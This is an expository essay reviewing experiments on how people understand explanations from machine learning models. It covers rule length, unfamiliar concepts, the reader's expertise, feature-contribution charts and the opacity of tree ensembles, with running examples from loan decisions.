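In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) asked 600 people whether recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens followed from a set of rules. The aliens were imaginary so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Each additional line of rules added between 3.3 and 3.8 seconds to the time people took to answer, so they needed nearly half a minute longer for ten lines than for two. Longer sets of rules also led to significantly more mistakes about medicines. Accuracy also fell for meals,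 but not by a statistically significant amount.

Lage and colleagues, a team with most of the same members, then recruited 900 people and added two tasks. Participants also had to work out a recommendation themselves and say whether a change in the alien's situation would make a given recommendation right or wrong. This time each extra line slowed participants by only a little over one second. The difference between the experiments makes it risky to extrapolate from ten lines to a hundred.

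In the experiment by Lage and colleagues, new concepts slowed people more than extra lines did. Suppose a lender defines "overstretched" as having a debt share above 40% and an income below £60,000, and then writes several rules about overstretched applicants. The rules become shorter, but the reader has to learn the term. Each new concept added about six seconds, so going from one concept to five added more than 20 seconds. Going from two lines of rules to ten added about 10 seconds. Repeating the same condition in several rules made little difference.

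People were between 8 and 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out recurring conditions in full than when the rules gave them names, although both teams had expected the names to save time. A chunk such as "CIA" saves memory only for people who already know it, and the participants were meeting each definition for the first time, with a different alien in each question. A loan officer who used the word "overstretched" every day might well benefit from it.

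Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of length, concepts or repetition on accuracy. They had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think people therefore took longer when the task was harder. They had also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left fewer than half of their recruits. With less careful readers, or a time limit, the same difficulty might have produced more errors. People did make significantly more mistakes when asked about the effect of a change than when asked to work out a recommendation. A refused applicant who wonders what to do next has the first kind of question.

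### Showing more of a simple model

Even a simple linear model can contain more information than people can use. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants used a linear model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. Some participants saw a model with two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area), and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights, and the other half saw a black box. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was presented.

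In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reanalysed their first two experiments, they found that the people who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights.

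Calculating a prediction from eight features takes eight multiplications and eight additions, far fewer than 100 operations. But these participants estimated prices without the worksheets that guided people through every step in Slack and colleagues' study. A limit on the number of steps means little unless it also specifies what help the reader has.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing the model's mistakes. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. People who saw the weights corrected these predictions less than people who saw a black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the unusual apartments. To test this, their fourth experiment added text pointing out the odd combination of rooms, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

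In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model. Those who saw its weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. This suggests that loan officers should look at the application before the scorecard. Publishing the scorecard's weights might help them reproduce a score but would not necessarily help them see when the score is wrong.

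### When longer rules are more convincing

The evidence so far favours small models, but people sometimes prefer longer rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues explain this by separating comprehensibility from plausibility. A model is more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. A rule that approved every loan would be comprehensible, but few people would accept it as a sensible policy.

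To test plausibility, Fürnkranz and colleagues collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules that algorithms had learned from real data. Each pair contained a short and a long rule that covered a similar number of cases. One short rule, for example, classed a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise. The long rule required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, exactly one ring and a brown spore print. The table gives the correlation between the length of a rule and people's preference for it, where a positive number means that they preferred longer rules:

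| Subject of the rules | Correlation with length | With a check on the meaning of "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of living in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic deaths by country | 0.05 | not reported |
| Film ratings | −0.01 | not reported |

The last two correlations in the middle column are statistically indistinguishable from zero. So people preferred longer rules on two of the four subjects and had no clear preference on the other two.

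Fürnkranz and colleagues connect this preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated with a fictional woman called Linda. After reading that Linda had been a politically active philosophy student, 85% of people judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. It can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The comparison with rules is inexact, because an extra condition can make a rule more reliable, as when a lender refuses only those people with high debt who also have low income. Preferring the longer rule is a mistake only if the extra conditions don't make it more reliable.

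Some participants may have misunderstood the word "and". "Friends and colleagues" usually includes people who are either, but in a rule "and" means both conditions must hold. When Fürnkranz and colleagues admitted only people who passed test questions about this, the preference for longer rules disappeared for rules about cities but remained for rules about mushrooms, so misreading can't be the whole explanation.

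A third experiment showed how people might come to prefer a longer rule on weak evidence. For the film ratings, participants now saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. One short rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%), and a longer one for 29 of 55 (53%). People tended to favour the rule with the higher percentage, and the number of films had no measurable effect on their preference, although a difference of one point means almost nothing with only 55 cases. Longer rules usually cover fewer cases, so ignoring the number of cases would tend to make people favour them.

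Specialists can also find short rules unconvincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which Kononenko found that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred explanations that gave a weight to every attribute of the patient.

These results are compatible with the experiments on speed and accuracy because the participants answered different questions. Lage and colleagues asked people how easy a set of rules was to use, and people rated shorter sets as easier. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked which rule was more believable. A lender who asks applicants whether an explanation seems reasonable is measuring its plausibility, and a longer explanation might score better. To find out whether applicants understand it, the lender has to give them new cases and count their mistakes.

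### Leaf counts in recent work

Experiments on people remain rare compared with new methods for building small trees, and most papers on these methods measure the size of a tree instead of how well people understand it. *Literati* (2026) describes a tree's interpretability as highly sensitive to the depth of its paths and the number of leaves. Its method reduces the number of leaves by allowing each node to use a test more complicated than a comparison with a single threshold. On a rice dataset, a tree built this way with 20 leaves matched the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40.

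The smaller tree may not be easier to follow, since part of the complexity has moved from the leaves into the tests. A question such as "Is income either below £20,000 or above £60,000?" saves a branch but takes longer to answer than "Is income at least £60,000?" Counting leaves misses this difference, which the findings on new concepts suggest would matter to people, although those experiments did not test questions of this form.

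*Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) uses path length as a proxy for the effort of following one decision and the number of leaves as a proxy for the size of the whole model, but warns that neither measure alone shows that people can interpret the model. In its experiments, loosening the limit on leaves raised their average number from 13.4 to 20.3 and the average path from 2.67 tests to 3.01, while balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) rose only from 0.827 to 0.836. A person tracing one case would hardly notice the difference, but someone checking the entire tree would have about 50% more leaves to read.

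Two other papers do test people, though neither settles how large a tree can be. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 participants used a decision tree to infer the next move in situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The study measured their speed, accuracy and trust, but it used only one tree, so it could not show the effect of size. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), an exploratory study with 73 participants, found a significant link between the complexity of solutions to combinatorial problems and which solutions people preferred as more interpretable. Like the judgments about mushrooms, these are preferences, and people may prefer a solution without being able to use it correctly.

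*Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes a way to choose decision trees by how well people understand them. In the experiments, people learned to use trees to identify patients who needed further tests for cancer, and their understanding varied with the characteristics of the tree. The researchers then trained a second model to predict how well people would understand a given tree, and used it to select trees for a task on Crohn's disease. People understood the selected trees significantly better and classified patients more accurately. A lender could do the same with loan officers, but the model would then predict what loan officers understand, and applicants might find different trees easier.

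## How much does the reader's knowledge change what is understood?

People's prior knowledge changes what they understand from an explanation, but researchers have shown this more clearly by teaching people than by comparing experts with novices. In one experiment, people who had learned what a chart leaves out were more than twice as likely to recognise a question that the chart couldn't answer. Comparisons between existing groups have mostly measured trust and opinions, and the groups often differed in many ways besides knowledge.

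Readers' understanding also depends on whether they have domain knowledge, as a loan officer does, or know about machine learning. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) point out in *EUCA* that researchers usually sort readers only by their technical knowledge of AI. This puts doctors and bankers in the same group as people who know nothing about medicine or lending.

### Why experts can hold more in mind

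Experts can remember more of a familiar situation than novices can, even if their memory is no better in general. The psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed this in 1973 with a chess master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each player looked at a position from a real game for five seconds, then tried to rebuild it from memory. On the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others.

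They concluded that the master remembered familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns. This is called chunking, and it also makes CIA easier to remember than three unrelated letters. A person who can hold four chunks in mind will remember four pieces if each chunk is one piece, but 16 if each chunk contains four.

People can follow a larger model when they know enough to group several of its conditions into one familiar idea, which is called chunking. Suppose a lender's rule is to refuse applicants who are under 25, have been in their job for less than a year, live with their parents, have only one credit card, opened it in the past year and have never had a loan. A novice has to remember all six conditions, while a loan officer may need to remember only two things, a person starting a career and a "thin file", which is lenders' term for a short credit history.

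The random boards suggest that this advantage depends on familiar patterns. A learning algorithm selects conditions that improve its predictions, whether or not they form a pattern that lenders recognise. In a random forest, each node is also limited to a random subset of the features. A rule that combines the purpose of a loan, the number of dependants and the age of the applicant's phone contract may be as hard for a loan officer to remember as for anyone else. Expertise should therefore help most when a model's rules follow categories that experts already use.

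### Knowing the subject

In randomised experiments, Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, asked participants to use a model's advice to predict either whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or what kind of forest covered a piece of land. Participants felt they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Wang and Yin compared four types of explanation and checked whether each one helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong.

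For predictions about forests, many of the explanations achieved none of these aims. For predictions about reoffending, explanations that showed how much each feature contributed achieved more of them than the other types did. This is probably because most people expect a long criminal record to raise the risk of reoffending, so they can compare the explanation with what they expect. Few people have any expectation about how altitude affects which trees grow.

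However, this experiment compared two topics, not two groups of people, and the topics differ in more than familiarity. It also relied on how much people thought they knew, and people may feel that they understand crime without being good at predicting it.

In a study of predictive policing, Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, compared 12 experts, all retired Dutch police officers, with 180 lay people who had never worked for the police. In each of eight rounds, participants chose where to send a patrol, saw an AI assistant's choice, and then made a final decision. The assistant explained its choice in text, in a visual display, in both, or not at all.

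Officers who received both text and visuals reported an average trust of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. Among lay people, the type of explanation had no significant effect on trust. No type of explanation helped either group follow the assistant when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. On average, the officers chose the correct location in about four of the eight rounds and the lay people in about three.

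The difference in trust is weak evidence about expertise. The 12 officers were split across four conditions, so each had only about three. One officer who saw no explanation thought predictive policing was fundamentally wrong and had rated their trust in such systems at 2 out of 10 before starting, which may have lowered the comparison group's average. Mehrotra and colleagues also gave everyone fictional diary notes and intelligence reports so that officers and lay people would share some knowledge of the area. This made the task more realistic for the officers but narrowed the difference in knowledge that the study was meant to examine.

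The two groups did describe working differently. In their written answers, 75% of the officers described an analytical approach, while 42% of the lay people described mostly following the assistant. Twelve lay people wrote that they accepted its answer when the explanation was too hard to follow. Half the officers reasoned for themselves before looking at the recommendation, but Mehrotra and colleagues think they then used the assistant to confirm what they already believed. Domain knowledge lets people challenge an explanation, but it can also make them too quick to accept one that agrees with them.

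Readers' opinions can have a similar effect. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge whether a model was fair. The participants' reactions to different styles of explanation depended partly on their prior views about algorithmic fairness. Two groups may therefore disagree about an explanation that both understand.

### Knowing machine learning

In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) noticed that people with different backgrounds reacted differently to the same system. How confident they felt and how understandable they found the explanations differed especially between people with technical knowledge of computing and people without it. Ehsan and Riedl proposed giving the same explanation to two related groups, such as the engineers and passengers of self-driving cars.

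*The Who in XAI*, a later study by Ehsan and colleagues, compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants judged several robots that explained their actions in different ways. One robot displayed only unlabelled numbers. Both groups put unwarranted faith in these numbers, but for different reasons. People with an AI background tended to assume the numbers would help them diagnose the robot's behaviour, even if they couldn't say what the numbers meant. People without one often took numbers they didn't understand as a sign of intelligence.

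The study measured perceptions, so it shows that background affects how people react to an explanation but doesn't show which group understands it better. It does suggest that technical training can create false confidence. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) concludes from research on the subject that experience with machine learning gives people expectations that can make them rely on explanations too much or too little. Even data scientists misread the explanation tools they use at work.

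A small study of a random forest separates technical knowledge from domain knowledge more clearly. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) trained 100 trees to recognise when a weather model and real observations disagreed about ice in the clouds. Their software displays the forest's rules together with feature attributions, which estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a prediction. Three specialists tried it, two who knew about visualising explanations and one who worked with weather data.

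The weather specialist found it harder to connect the rules with the attributions. This takes technical knowledge, because the number of rules that mention a feature doesn't measure its effect. A test deep in a tree adds to the number of rules even if very few cases reach it. For example, the lowest altitude of a weather event appeared in many of the forest's rules, but its attributions were mostly close to zero. A reader who didn't know why could easily take it for one of the most important features, much as people do with the feature at the root of a single tree.

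All three specialists agreed that they could identify the features behind the predictions, but only one agreed that they understood *why* the model had made a prediction. The other two were unsure. Three people are too few to show how common such difficulties are, but the weather specialist had plenty of domain knowledge and still lacked what was needed to understand the display.

### Features that the reader cannot interpret

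Readers also need to know what the features mean. The weather forest uses 32 features, including the skewness of cloud ice content, which measures how lopsided the distribution of ice is. Low skewness was typical of events in which the model and the observations both detected ice. A meteorologist can consider whether that makes physical sense, but most other people would learn only that an unfamiliar quantity was low.

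Better names solve part of this problem by connecting features to knowledge the reader already has. Almost anyone can understand the column "height_min" when it is renamed "lowest altitude of the event". A lay reader can at least tell what a number called "lopsidedness of cloud ice" describes, but not what a low value means for the weather, because that requires knowledge a name can't supply.

Even everyday facts can become hard to read when analysts prepare them for a computer. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues also trained a forest of 200 trees on a well-known set of 1,000 German credit applicants. The data record the status of each applicant's checking account in several yes-or-no columns, one for each possible status. One column is "no checking account", and a "no" in this column raised the predicted risk according to all three attribution methods, though only weakly according to one. The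 reader has to work out that "no" means the applicant has an account. Renaming the column "has a checking account" and swapping its values would remove the double negative without changing the model's predictions. Judging whether having an account *should* raise the risk would still take some knowledge of German banking.

An analyst can also regroup the columns. Suppose an applicant's account is overdrawn and the Shapley values for the predicted risk are as follows (the numbers are invented):

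| Column | Applicant's value | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|
| No checking account | no | +0.03 |
| Balance below 0 | yes | +0.05 |
| Balance from 0 to 200 marks | no | −0.01 |
| Balance of 200 marks or more | no | +0.01 |
| **Checking account status** | **overdrawn** | **+0.08** |

The Shapley values of a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction, so the analyst can replace the four rows with their total. This total may differ slightly from the value that the status would have received as a single feature, but it gives the reader one fact about the applicant to think about instead of four.

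Regrouping depends on chunking, so it works best with groups that readers already know. "Checking account status" needs no explanation, but the newly invented concepts in Lage and colleagues' experiment slowed people down.

### Teaching people what an explanation leaves out

Jin and colleagues recommend twelve forms of explanation that they think people can understand without technical knowledge. One is a chart of how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) found in *Explanation Navigator* that people without technical training can read such a chart correctly and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support.

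They first interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. All nine could say which features had contributed most to a score. But four thought the contributions showed how the score would change if a feature increased. One reasoned that if three features had contributed negatively, the applicant needed to increase them.

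The four-rule loan tree shows why this inference fails. Take the applicant who earns £80,000, spends 35% of it on debt and missed three payments. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and suppose that each of the tree's three tests is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others. The average prediction is then 0.5, and the Shapley values for this applicant are:

- missed payments: −0.375
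- debt share: −0.25
- income: +0.125

The contributions add up to −0.5, which takes the prediction from 0.5 to 0, a refusal. Although debt share counted against the applicant, paying off debt would change nothing, since in this tree only *more* debt would help. A reader might still advise paying some off, because the chart correctly shows the contribution of the present debt share but not what would happen at a different one.

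Giving the interviewees more charts didn't reliably correct such mistakes. Several kept relying on the chart they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they had already concluded. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that tells people when the chart in front of them can't answer their question, explains why, and provides a chart that can.

The study tested the chatbot with 316 people, 71% of whom reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. Each person studied either a chart of feature contributions or a set of curves showing how one applicant's score would change as each feature varied. Some received only a short note about what the chart showed. Others used the full chatbot or a limited version that explained the chart's limits but did not provide another chart. Then, without the chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. Six of the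 questions could not be answered from the chart, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Help before the test | Contributions: answerable questions correct | Contributions: unanswerable questions recognised | Curves: unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short note | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
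| Full chatbot | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of experts with novices. Xuan and colleagues randomly assigned people to the different kinds of help, and those who studied the same type of chart took the same test, so the differences between them must come from the help they received beforehand. People also did better on the answerable questions, so they hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time.

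Extra time may explain part of the improvement, since people with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10. But people spent almost the same time with either version of the chatbot, and the full version led by 16 percentage points for contributions and 26 for curves. Even with its help, people failed to recognise more than a third of the unanswerable questions. They also took the test straight after using the chatbot, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

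### Fitting the explanation to the reader

Another approach is to adapt the explanation instead of the reader's knowledge. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, 2026) did this by changing only the order of the sentences. In the first stage, 122 people wrote down how they interpreted four situations, such as choosing a phone plan or a meal-kit service. Each situation came with six pieces of information, including the price, the availability and the conditions of use. Software then estimated which pieces each person emphasised and which they tended to mention together.

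In the second stage, the same people read explanations of why a system recommended a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop or a concert. Each explanation had six sentences with fixed wording. Participants answered two questions about each one after it had disappeared from the screen:

| Basis for the order of the sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The reader's own earlier interpretations | 86.5% |
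| A language model's choice, using the same information about the reader | 73.0% |
| Another participant's earlier interpretations | 66.0% |
| The average of all other participants | 63.9% |

The personal order helped even though people spent no longer reading it. But a gain of 20 points from order alone is surprisingly large and needs replication. People could no longer see the text, so some of the gain may have come from remembering it better. The benefit also varied with the subject, and the language model's order did better for one of the four recommendations. The explanations described events that people might attend, not the workings of a model. The experiment therefore shows that readers take in the same sentences differently, but not that this method would help anyone understand a forest.

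Other personal characteristics have been less useful for predicting understanding. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, studied 149 people who used a system that flagged inappropriate comments and explained its decisions. Of the many characteristics they examined, only age and the personality trait of openness to experience were related to how well people actually understood the system. They question whether it is worth personalising explanations to such fine details.

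Adapting an explanation to an obvious need can fail too. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) gave 455 people heatmaps, which use colour to mark the parts of an image that influenced a model. People with visual impairments performed about as well as the others but felt less confident. A colour scale designed for people with colour-vision deficiencies didn't close this confidence gap and sometimes widened it. A more basic problem was that participants overall could barely tell when the right answer was yes. They said yes in 70% of the cases where it was right and 67% of the cases where it was wrong, yet their average confidence was 73%.

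Language models make it easy to write a different explanation for every reader. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) uses them to explain work plans for teams of robots and people, such as a crew on a building site. The system distinguishes between technical experts, domain experts and non-experts. It estimates each reader's attention and understanding from feedback, such as whether the reader accepts an explanation, and adjusts the tone, structure and amount of detail. The researchers also asked 32 people what they thought of the explanations.

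Learning from whether people accept an explanation is risky, because they often accept explanations they have misread. The interviewees who drew false conclusions from the credit card charts rarely noticed that anything was missing, so they would have had no reason to ask for a different explanation. A lender using such a system could instead ask applicants a question with a known answer, such as whether paying off a credit card would have changed the decision, and rewrite the explanation for those who get it wrong.

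## Why is a forest opaque when each of its trees can be read?

A person can read every tree in a large ensemble and still not understand the ensemble, because each prediction depends on all the trees together, and the trees can combine in far more ways than there are leaves. However, size alone does not make a model opaque, since some large ensembles have a short description that a reader with the right background knowledge can follow.

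### Counting the rules

Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, predicted household income from a survey of about 4,000 Americans. A decision tree with four rules accounted for 28% of the variation in income among people outside the training data. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each with a depth of 6, accounted for 55%. A tree of depth 6 has at most 2⁶ = 64 leaves and 63 tests, so the whole ensemble has up to

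500 × 64 = 32,000 rules and 500 × 63 = 31,500 tests

Someone who read one rule a minute for 40 hours a week would finish in about 13 weeks.

A single prediction takes less work because each case follows only one path through each tree. With six comparisons per path and 500 trees, it still requires 3,000 comparisons and a sum of 500 numbers. At five seconds each, the comparisons alone take more than four hours. If a path with d tests takes 3d + 2 operations, each tree takes 20 operations and the ensemble takes about 10,000.

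Even a person who spent four hours reading the rules would not find one that explains the result. In a single tree, the one rule an applicant matches gives the decision, but in this ensemble each applicant matches 500 rules, and each rule contributes a small number to a score. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score above 0, and one applicant scores −0.3 (the numbers are invented). Of the 500 trees, 240 raised the score by a total of 4.1 and 260 lowered it by a total of 4.4. The largest single reduction was 0.15, so removing any one tree would leave the applicant below 0, and no single rule is the reason for the refusal.

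### Regions and leaves

The trees also overlap, because each applicant lands in one leaf of every tree. Three trees that each split once, on debt share, missed payments and income, have six leaves in total, but applicants can land in eight different combinations of them. Ten such trees on ten different features have 20 leaves and 1,024 combinations. Thirty trees on thirty different features have 60 leaves and more than a billion combinations.

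Hara and Hayashi (2016), in *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*, call each of these combinations a region. Two cases are in the same region if they reach the same leaf in each tree, so the ensemble gives them the same output. To write the ensemble as a list of rules, each sufficient to determine the output for the cases it covers, an analyst needs one rule per region, except where neighbouring regions have the same output and can merge.

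*On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (Komusiewicz, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes how to turn an ensemble into one large tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. For 500 trees with 64 leaves each, this could produce 64⁵⁰⁰ leaves, a number with 904 digits. Most of those leaves would be impossible to reach because they require contradictory answers, such as an income below £20,000 in one tree and above £60,000 in another. If the lender uses 16 numerical features and the trees' 31,500 tests are spread evenly over them, with no threshold repeated, the tests cut each feature into about 1,970 intervals. At most 1,970¹⁶ leaves, or about 5 × 10⁵², could then be reached.

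Each region has its own rule, which is fairly short but extremely narrow. An applicant may meet 3,000 conditions on the way through the trees, but only the tightest lower and upper limits on each feature matter, so 32 conditions are enough for 16 features. The rule might require an income between £61,240 and £61,310 and a debt share between 34.7% and 34.9%, along with limits on the other 14 features. Anyone who met all of these conditions would get the same result, but probably no other applicant does. Someone who earned £100 more would fall into another region, and the rule doesn't show whether the lender would approve that person.

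An ensemble can have many regions even when the pattern in its data is simple. Hara and Hayashi generated 1,000 random points in a square and divided the square into quarters. Points in two diagonally opposite quarters had a value of about 1, and points in the other two had about 0. Four rules would describe this pattern, but a boosted ensemble trained on the points cut the square into 744 regions. That is fewer than two training points per region, so most of the boundaries can't reflect anything real. In a longer version of their paper, they show that the first five trees alone produced about 1,000 regions.

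### A forest that fits in one sentence

Suppose a lender asks each applicant n yes-or-no questions, where n is odd and "yes" is always the better answer. Its forest has one tree for each question. A tree votes to approve if the answer is yes and to refuse if it is no, and the majority decides. Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu (2023), in *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees*, use this forest to study what happens when an analyst tries to manage with fewer trees. With three questions, the smallest single tree that makes the same decisions is:

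```
Do debt repayments take 40% of income or less?
├─ yes: At most one missed payment?
│       ├─ yes: approve
│       └─ no:  Income at least £60,000?
│               ├─ yes: approve
│               └─ no:  refuse
└─ no:  At most one missed payment?
        ├─ yes: Income at least £60,000?
        │       ├─ yes: approve
        │       └─ no:  refuse
        └─ no:  refuse
```

This tree has six leaves, as many as the three small trees together. As n increases, the single tree grows much faster than the forest. Komusiewicz and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. For the majority vote, their argument depends on applicants who win or lose by one vote.

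Take an applicant with exactly (n + 1)/2 yes answers, the smallest possible majority. The path to this applicant's leaf has to test every one of those answers. If it skipped one, a person who answered no to that question and gave the same answers to all the others would reach the same leaf, and the tree would approve someone whom the majority refuses. Everyone else in the leaf must therefore share all (n + 1)/2 yes answers. Anyone who also won by one vote can have no further yes answers, so that person's answers are identical to the first applicant's. The same reasoning works for applicants who lose by one vote. Each leaf can therefore contain only one of these close results, and the tree needs at least as many leaves as there are close results:

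2·C(n, (n − 1)/2)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n items. A tree that takes the questions in a fixed order and stops as soon as the outcome is decided has exactly this many leaves, so no smaller tree works.

| Questions | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the smallest equivalent tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | 22 | 924 |
| 101 | 202 | about 4 × 10²⁹ |

No computer could store the tree for 101 questions. But the rule "approve the applicant if at least 51 of the 101 answers are yes" describes the model completely. Anyone who can count can apply it, even though the forest takes 505 operations per applicant, about five times the number at which Slack and colleagues thought people might start to struggle. They can also reason about cases they haven't seen. For example, an applicant with 60 yes answers would be refused only if at least ten of those answers changed to no.

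The sentence is short because it uses the idea of a majority. If the lender gives someone the 924-leaf tree for 11 questions without mentioning voting, that reader has 924 rules to learn unless they recognise the majority vote. A reader who does can treat the whole tree as one familiar idea, much as a chess master remembers a castled king as a single group of pieces.

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they translate forests into logic. In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) point out that majority votes become exponentially long when written in one standard format, a list of conditions that must all hold. For 101 questions, the list needs a condition for every possible group of 51, requiring at least one yes in that group. Ji and Darwiche instead build a circuit that sorts the votes so that every yes comes before every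 no, then takes the middle vote as the result. The circuit is far smaller because it can express sorting, which the list can't.

### When no short description exists

Forests trained on real data vary just as much. Ji and Darwiche compare the sizes of several forests and their equivalent decision diagrams, which are flowcharts whose branches can rejoin. A forest of 100 trees with 2,904 nodes, trained on a dataset called mofn-3-7-10, had a diagram of 15 nodes. A forest of 50 trees with 630 nodes, trained on appendicitis data, had a diagram of 1,118,961 nodes. The larger forest was therefore much simpler in this format. Another format might reverse the order, since a model that needs a huge diagram may have a short description of another kind.

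Some of an ensemble's size also comes from redundancy. A learning algorithm may split a group in which 90% of borrowers repaid into one where 95% repaid and another where 80% did. The split separates the borrowers better, but if each leaf must predict yes or no, both leaves will predict repayment and the test won't affect the decision. In *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding the smallest tree that makes exactly the same decisions as a given one. They applied it to ensembles built with AdaBoost, an early form of boosting in which trees cast weighted votes. In many of the ensembles with shallow trees, the method removed more than 15% of the leaves without changing any possible prediction. Removing 15% of 32,000 rules would still leave 27,200.

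A forest may have no short description. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible kinds of applicant, and a model can approve or refuse each kind. This allows 2^1,048,576 different models, a number with more than 315,000 digits. A page of 3,000 characters, with 100 symbols to choose from, can be filled in only 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ ways. So almost none of the possible models have a description that fits on a page, whatever language it uses. A trained forest reflects patterns in its data, so it is not a random choice from these models, but nothing in the training procedure makes those patterns easy to put into words.

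A random forest approves an applicant if more than half of its trees vote to approve. In the 101-question forest, each vote is a fact about the applicant, such as having missed at most one payment. But in an ordinary forest, tree 317 may vote to approve because the applicant meets a dozen conditions that have no common name, so the reader still has to work through the trees to use the rule.

### Knowing the method and knowing the model

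A statistician who has never seen a lender's forest can still know a good deal about how it behaves. If the forest predicts how many days late a borrower will pay, it can't predict a longer delay than any in its training data, because each leaf contains an average of past delays. Training it again with new random draws would change the trees but should change most predictions only slightly. But the statistician can't work out from these facts whether the forest would refuse a particular applicant, or whether one fewer missed payment would change the decision.

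Sokol and Flach draw on work by Kulesza and colleagues that separates the completeness of someone's understanding (how generally it applies) from its soundness (how accurate it is about a particular case). They also cite the vision scientist David Marr, who argued that nobody can understand how birds fly by studying only feathers, because a feather's shape makes sense only in light of aerodynamics. The statistician has the opposite problem of knowing theory that applies to all random forests but few details about this one. A loan officer who has used the forest for years may be good at guessing its decisions but have no idea how it was trained.

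Someone who knows how a forest is trained can see why reading a few of its trees isn't enough. Breiman (2001) found that removing a random 2% or 3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error rate. The samples used to train a forest's trees differ much more than this, so a person who has read ten trees in a forest of 500 can't assume that the other 490 are similar.

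### Breiman's verdict

Breiman, who helped invent both decision trees and random forests, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because tracing how 100 trees reached a vote was "a Herculean task". Forests were often much more accurate. A single tree misidentified letters 12.4% of the time and a forest 3.4%, but in predicting diabetes, a forest reduced the error only from 25.3% to 24.2%.

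Breiman's A+ for the interpretability of single trees was generous. His evidence was a large tree about delays in Colorado's criminal courts, which he had presented to the state's judges. One of its tests separated District N, where cases took longer. Afterwards he overheard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge had understood one test, helped by some knowledge of the district, and may have understood little of the rest of the tree.

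Breiman did not think the F he gave forests for interpretability mattered much, because he thought a model's purpose is to provide accurate information, and it doesn't have to be simple to do that. In one of his examples, 32 of 155 hepatitis patients died, so predicting that everyone would survive gives an error rate of 20.6%. A logistic regression with all 19 variables had an error rate of 17.4%, and its weights suggested that variables 7 and 11 were the most important. But a regression with only those two variables had an error rate of 22.9%, which is worse than predicting survival for everyone.

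A random forest had an error rate of 12.3%. Permutation importance, Breiman's shuffling test, identified variables 12 and 17 as the most important. A forest that used either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and using both was no better because they were highly correlated. Without having to read any of the trees, Breiman concluded that either variable alone carried nearly all the predictive information.

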